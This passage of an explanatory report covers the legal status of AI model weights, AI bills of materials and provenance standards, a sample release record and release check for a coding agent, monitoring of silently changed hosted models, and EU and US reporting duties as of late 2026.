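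European law also has a separate database right, which protects investment in collecting and checking data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2004 that this right doesn't cover investment in creating data, and parameters look more created than collected. British law has had a rule for computer-generated works with no human author, which might suit weights better, though the government has considered abolishing it.

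The Munich court found that model weights contained copies of song lyrics from the training data. This doesn't affect whether the company that made the weights holds copyright in them, since a file could contain somebody else's song without being the company's copyrighted work.

If copyright doesn't protect weights, a licence can still work as a contract, but only against people who agreed to it. Someone who signs an agreement, or clicks to accept the terms before a download, is probably bound by it, while someone who gets a converted copy from a third party's page probably isn't. Cursor presumably had a contract with Fireworks, and Fireworks had one with Moonshot. If Cursor had broken its contract, Moonshot might have had to complain to Fireworks, because Moonshot wasn't necessarily a party to that contract.

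Contract law also gives an owner weaker remedies than copyright does. Moonshot would normally have to prove its losses from the missing label, which are hard to quantify. It couldn't have copies removed with a DMCA notice, which requires a copyright. US federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that resembles a copyright claim too closely, and courts disagree about when. One appeals court enforced a licence on a telephone database in ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), but another rejected the lyrics site Genius's contract claim against Google in 2022.

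Other laws fill only some of the gaps. Trade secret law can protect weights that a company keeps private, but not weights it has published. Trademark law lets Moonshot stop others from misusing the name Kimi, but not force Cursor to display it. Copyright probably protects the ordinary program code in a model's repository, though a company can often replace that code and keep the weights. So the signed agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires from larger hosts is more useful to Moonshot than another paragraph in the licence file, because it would bind those hosts even if a court decided that nobody owns the weights.

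## Inventories, release checks and legal duties

A company can follow a model's licence only if somebody there knows which model its product uses. Other checks depend on similar information. For example, a server can't reject an altered prompt unless it has a list of approved ones. Governments and standards bodies now want companies to keep such facts in a machine-readable record, which a pipeline can compare with each release.

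### Approving the parts together

*Supply Chain, Provenance, and Approved Artifacts* proposes separate chains of trust for code, model and prompt. It also makes sense to approve the three as a set, because a test result applies only to the combination tested. The word limit in Claude Code's prompt lowered the scores of two models, but it might not have lowered another model's. If Heron has three prompt versions, two models and two permission settings in use, customers may be running any of 12 combinations, and testing one shows little about the other 11.

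OWASP recommends that companies use version control for prompts, weights and agent settings, and for the human feedback and reward functions used to train a model. It also recommends protecting any library of ready-made plans that an agent uses, and checking connectors to outside tools for passwords written into their code.

Retesting every new combination slows releases. Correcting a spelling mistake in Heron's prompt creates a new combination, which strictly needs the whole set of tests again. Many teams will want a shorter test for small changes, but then somebody has to decide whether a one-line change, such as Claude Code's word limit, counts as small.

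### What a bill of materials records

The usual record for ordinary software is a software bill of materials (SBOM). In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations replaced the 2021 US baseline for SBOMs. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* counts 17 required fields, up from seven. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) includes each component's hash and licence, and a signature on the SBOM itself. If a field is empty, the SBOM's author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

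The baseline applies to AI software but has no AI-specific fields. An SBOM "may exclude non-code files", so Heron's makers could leave out its system prompt, which is plain text, and still meet the baseline. They could also include it, since CISA allows security-relevant files such as configurations.

For AI, CISA refers to a list of 50 elements in seven groups that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. The elements for a model include its producer, version, licence, ancestry and training, and the hash of its weights. Those for a dataset include its origin and sensitivity. Other elements describe which outside services receive data and whether those services log it. The software tools a system uses count as components, but no element covers the system prompt. The working group considered but left out an agent's degree of autonomy, which could help people judge how much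 damage a compromise might do.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) doubt that this list can serve as a minimum. The G7 document describes its elements as "not mandatory", and some of them, such as "security controls", are open-ended. Friedman and Leiserson suggest a shorter list that companies could mostly fill in today, with the names, versions, hashes, licences and suppliers of models and datasets. It records a model's maker separately from its supplier. The two often differ, as when Moonshot makes a model and an inference provider runs it.

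Two file formats are in wide use. One is OWASP's CycloneDX, an international standard. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) covers the current version, 1.7. In this format a model is a component like any other. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends identifying the model by the exact commit of its Hugging Face repository and giving each quantised file its own entry. The record can also include datasets, test results, known limitations, and the hardware and software used for training.

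SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. FOSSA's *SPDX 3.0* mentions fields for a dataset's type, size and availability. SPDX links entries with typed relationships, such as "trained on", so a program can trace a product to a model and then to a dataset. Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026) reports that the next version has 76 relationship types, up from 59. SPDX released a candidate of that version for testing in January (SPDX, 2026).

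### Prompts and instruction files

Prompts don't fit either format well. The CycloneDX guide recommends listing "prompt templates" as components, but its example is a chat template, which defines the markers that separate the operator's words from the user's. Unlike a system prompt, which belongs to the product, that template belongs to the model. CycloneDX can describe configurations, so Heron's makers could list the prompt as a file with a hash. But they would have to invent their own fields to record which tests the prompt passed, and another company's software might not be able to interpret them.

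A prompt that a program assembles at run time, like Gemini CLI's, has no single file to hash. The record can list the pieces and the code that joins them, but the number of possible prompts grows quickly. Ten optional passages that Heron can switch on or off independently allow 1,024 combinations.

Heron's makers can record the instruction files they ship, such as skills, but not a customer's CLAUDE.md file, which they don't see before release and which varies by customer. The customer would need to keep its own record of those files.

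According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, a record in version 2.0 will be able to list an agent's permissions, the tools it may call and where it needs human approval. A separate part will describe what the agent has done. The project planned to release this version in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December.

### What SLSA and in-toto attest

An author can fill in a bill of materials wrongly, by accident or on purpose. A provenance record adds signed evidence of how a release was produced. Many projects base their records on two open-source frameworks, in-toto and SLSA.

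An in-toto attestation is a signed statement that contains an artifact's name and hash, the type of claim and the claim itself. The claim might be that a build server made the file from a certain commit, or that the file passed a test. A project's owner can also sign a layout, which lists the required steps and who may carry out each one. The record of each step contains the hashes of the files that went in and came out. If somebody swaps a file between building and packaging, the hash recorded at the start of packaging won't match the one recorded at the end of the build.

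SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how far people can trust such evidence. Build level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the build's steps. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, adds levels for source code, the highest of which requires a second person to review changes.

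The source levels suit a prompt file well, because it sits in a repository like code. Weights are harder to verify. A sceptic can check a reproducible software build by repeating it and comparing hashes, but retraining a large model costs millions and would rarely produce identical weights. In practice, outsiders have to trust the training company's signature. A valid provenance record, like a valid signature, doesn't show that the content is safe.

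### The record for one release

A simplified record for Heron 4.2.0, with shortened hashes, might look like this:

```json
{
  "release": "heron 4.2.0",
  "package": {"file": "dist/cli.js", "commit": "9f31c0e", "sha256": "a96d..."},
  "prompt": {"file": "prompts/system.md", "sha256": "5b1e...",
             "author": "Dana", "approved_by": "Luis"},
  "models": [
    {"name": "Kimi K2.5", "run_by": "Heron", "weights_sha256": "c07a...",
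     "licence": "Modified MIT", "review_at_monthly_revenue": 20000000},
    {"name": "summary-2026-10-15", "run_by": "Provider B",
     "weights_sha256": "withheld", "licence": "Provider B's terms"}
  ],
  "tools": {"read_files": "project only", "run_tests": "sandbox",
            "delete_files": "ask user", "open_websites": "deny"},
  "instruction_files": [
    {"file": "skills/review.md", "sha256": "e44d...", "approved_by": "Luis"}
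  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {"name": "parser", "version": "3.1.4", "sha256": "71f2...", "licence": "MIT"}
  ],
  "providers": [
    {"name": "Provider B", "receives": "text to summarise", "retention": "zero"}
  ]
}
```

Heron runs its main model on its own servers, so its makers can hash the weights. They rent a smaller closed model from Provider B to summarise long conversations. The retention entry records what Provider B promised, which the pipeline cannot verify.

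The release check runs after the pipeline builds the package and before it signs anything. The check unpacks the package, hashes every file and looks for each hash in the record. An unlisted file stops the release, much as an allow-list keeps out a stray source map. The check then compares the new record with the company's rules and with the record for version 4.1.0.

| What happens | Result of the check |
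|---|---|
| Dana changes a word in the prompt after Luis approved it | Stops, because the hash differs |
| Dana also puts the new hash in the record | Stops, because Luis never approved that hash |
| `open_websites` changes from "deny" to "allow" | Stops until a reviewer accepts the wider permission |
| An engineer adds a library under the GPL | Stops for a licence review |
| Monthly revenue passes $20 million | Stops until Heron displays the name "Kimi K2.5" |
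| Provider B replaces the model behind its name | Passes |

For the second row to work, the check has to look for an attestation that contains the prompt's hash and that Luis signed with his own key. A name in a text file isn't enough, because Dana could type "Luis" too. Dana also shouldn't be able to edit the check or its list of people who may approve prompts.

The revenue check also has to run on a timer, not only at each release.

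### When a hosted model changes without notice

The last row passes because the pipeline can compare only the model's name, since Provider B keeps its weights secret. Many providers offer a general name that always points to their newest model and a dated name that they promise to keep fixed. The dated name protects Heron from planned upgrades, but the provider could still quantise the model to save money or change its hidden instructions without changing the name.

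Heron's makers can look for such changes by giving the model the same tasks every day. Suppose it solved 90% of them before release, and the daily test has 200 tasks. If chance affects each task independently, the daily score has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

A fall to 83% is more than three standard errors, so something has almost certainly changed, but a fall to 87% could easily be chance. To detect a three-point drop as clearly, the team would need about 900 tasks a day, which would reduce the standard error to one point. A test like this also detects only changes that affect its tasks, so a test in English would miss a decline in the model's ability to summarise Korean.

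When the score falls, the monitor can withdraw approval of version 4.2.0 and alert an engineer. The engineer can't roll back the model, because the old weights are on Provider B's machines, if they still exist. Heron's makers could switch to a second model they have already tested with the same prompt and tools, or turn off the summaries for a while.

CISA acknowledges a similar difficulty with cloud software, which may change so often that a new SBOM for each version would overwhelm both the people who produce SBOMs and those who use them. It suggests that an API could provide snapshots instead. A model host could similarly include a signed hash of the current weights with its answers, so that customers would know when the model had changed without learning what was in it.

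### How complete the records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a free OWASP tool to generate inventories for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scores its own inventories out of 100, and the average was 54.3.

That average overstates how useful the inventories are. No model scored below 46.6, because the tool itself fills in the fields that the format requires, which are worth 20 points, and much of the basic identification. The best score was 68.7, so all the differences between good and bad documentation fall within about 22 points.

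A licence appeared in 73% of the inventories, datasets in 39% and technical limitations in 17%. Almost all the inventories had a description, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.2%, contained more than a placeholder.

None of the 97,940 inventories listed an intended use, even though publishers often describe intended uses on their models' pages. The tool probably fails to find the information there or to put it in the right field, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect the results. Their study shows what one automatic tool can recover from public pages, and publishers may well know much more.

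The researchers generated these inventories themselves, so the study doesn't show how many publishers supply one. Evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. Friedman and Leiserson know of several companies that sell AI inventories and of more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally. Evidence about signatures is also weak. NVIDIA and IBM sign models, but that doesn't show what share of all published models is signed.

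People also make mistakes when they write these records by hand. In an example from OWASP CycloneDX's own guide, the entry for the nccl library lists version 2.19.3, but the identifier beside it ends in 2.29.2. Both are well-formed, so software that checks only the format would accept them.

### Whether inventories become paperwork

A company could easily generate an inventory with a free tool, attach it to a contract and never look at it again. CISA's baseline does little to prevent this. TechInformed points out that the baseline has no test for missing components, and CISA treats the accuracy and completeness of an SBOM as outside the document's scope. Yet CISA expects a customer to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the faulty component. That conclusion could be dangerous if the SBOM is incomplete.

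Friedman and Leiserson reply that the point is to manage risk and compliance for its own sake is useless. They suggest first requiring producers to know what is in their products and be able to answer questions about it, whatever format their records take. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of their software components without prescribing its details. A customer can then test a supplier with a specific question. After an attack like the one on axios, Heron's makers could search their records for the malicious versions in seconds, while a company without records would have to unpack its old releases one by one.

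This is a good answer for hashes, versions and permissions, because a pipeline uses them and a wrong entry tends to cause a noticeable problem. It is less convincing for training data. Friedman and Leiserson concede that many of the largest developers treat their data as a trade secret, so those fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They would mark each gap as a "known unknown". That is more honest than leaving the field blank, but if every leading model has the same gap, the label won't help a customer choose between them.

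The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also accepts that an inventory isn't enough by itself and must be connected to tools that search for known flaws. Heron's makers could start with the few fields their pipeline can check and leave those that need written explanations for later.

### Duties in force by December 2026

Neither CISA's baseline nor the G7 list is law, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the G7 list could help companies meet some obligations under the EU's AI Act. Starting December 11, 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require an SBOM from manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include most software sold for installation. The SBOM must cover at least the components the product uses directly, and manufacturers don't have to publish it.

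The Act's reporting rules have applied since September 11, 2026, including to products already on the market by then. A manufacturer must report a flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting its product's security, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must first send an early warning, then a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the problem. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification.

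Heron's makers must follow these rules if they sell the installed agent in the EU. If somebody added malicious code to a release, the makers would have to send the early warning within a day of finding out, and a good release record would help them quickly identify which versions contained the code. The Act does not usually cover a service that runs entirely on a server, unless an installed product needs that service to work.

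Two other sets of rules apply to the companies that train the largest models. The table shows how quickly each kind of company must make its first report.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 5 days |
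| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The code of practice explains how to comply with the AI Act, which has required adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" since August 2025. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. Signatories choose a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, roughly the opponents in RAND's SL3. For unreleased weights, the code's measures include encryption, strict access control, and a register of every device and location that holds a copy.

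Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirement another way. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The code doesn't require these security measures for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This fits the argument that secrecy is useful only while a model can do something that downloadable ones can't. A company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

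California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish a safety framework and follow it if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework has to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes, but the law doesn't set a required level of security. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury.

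The White House commitments are newer and voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Until those standards appear, it isn't clear whether the auditors will have to examine how a company approves a prompt or who can copy its weights.
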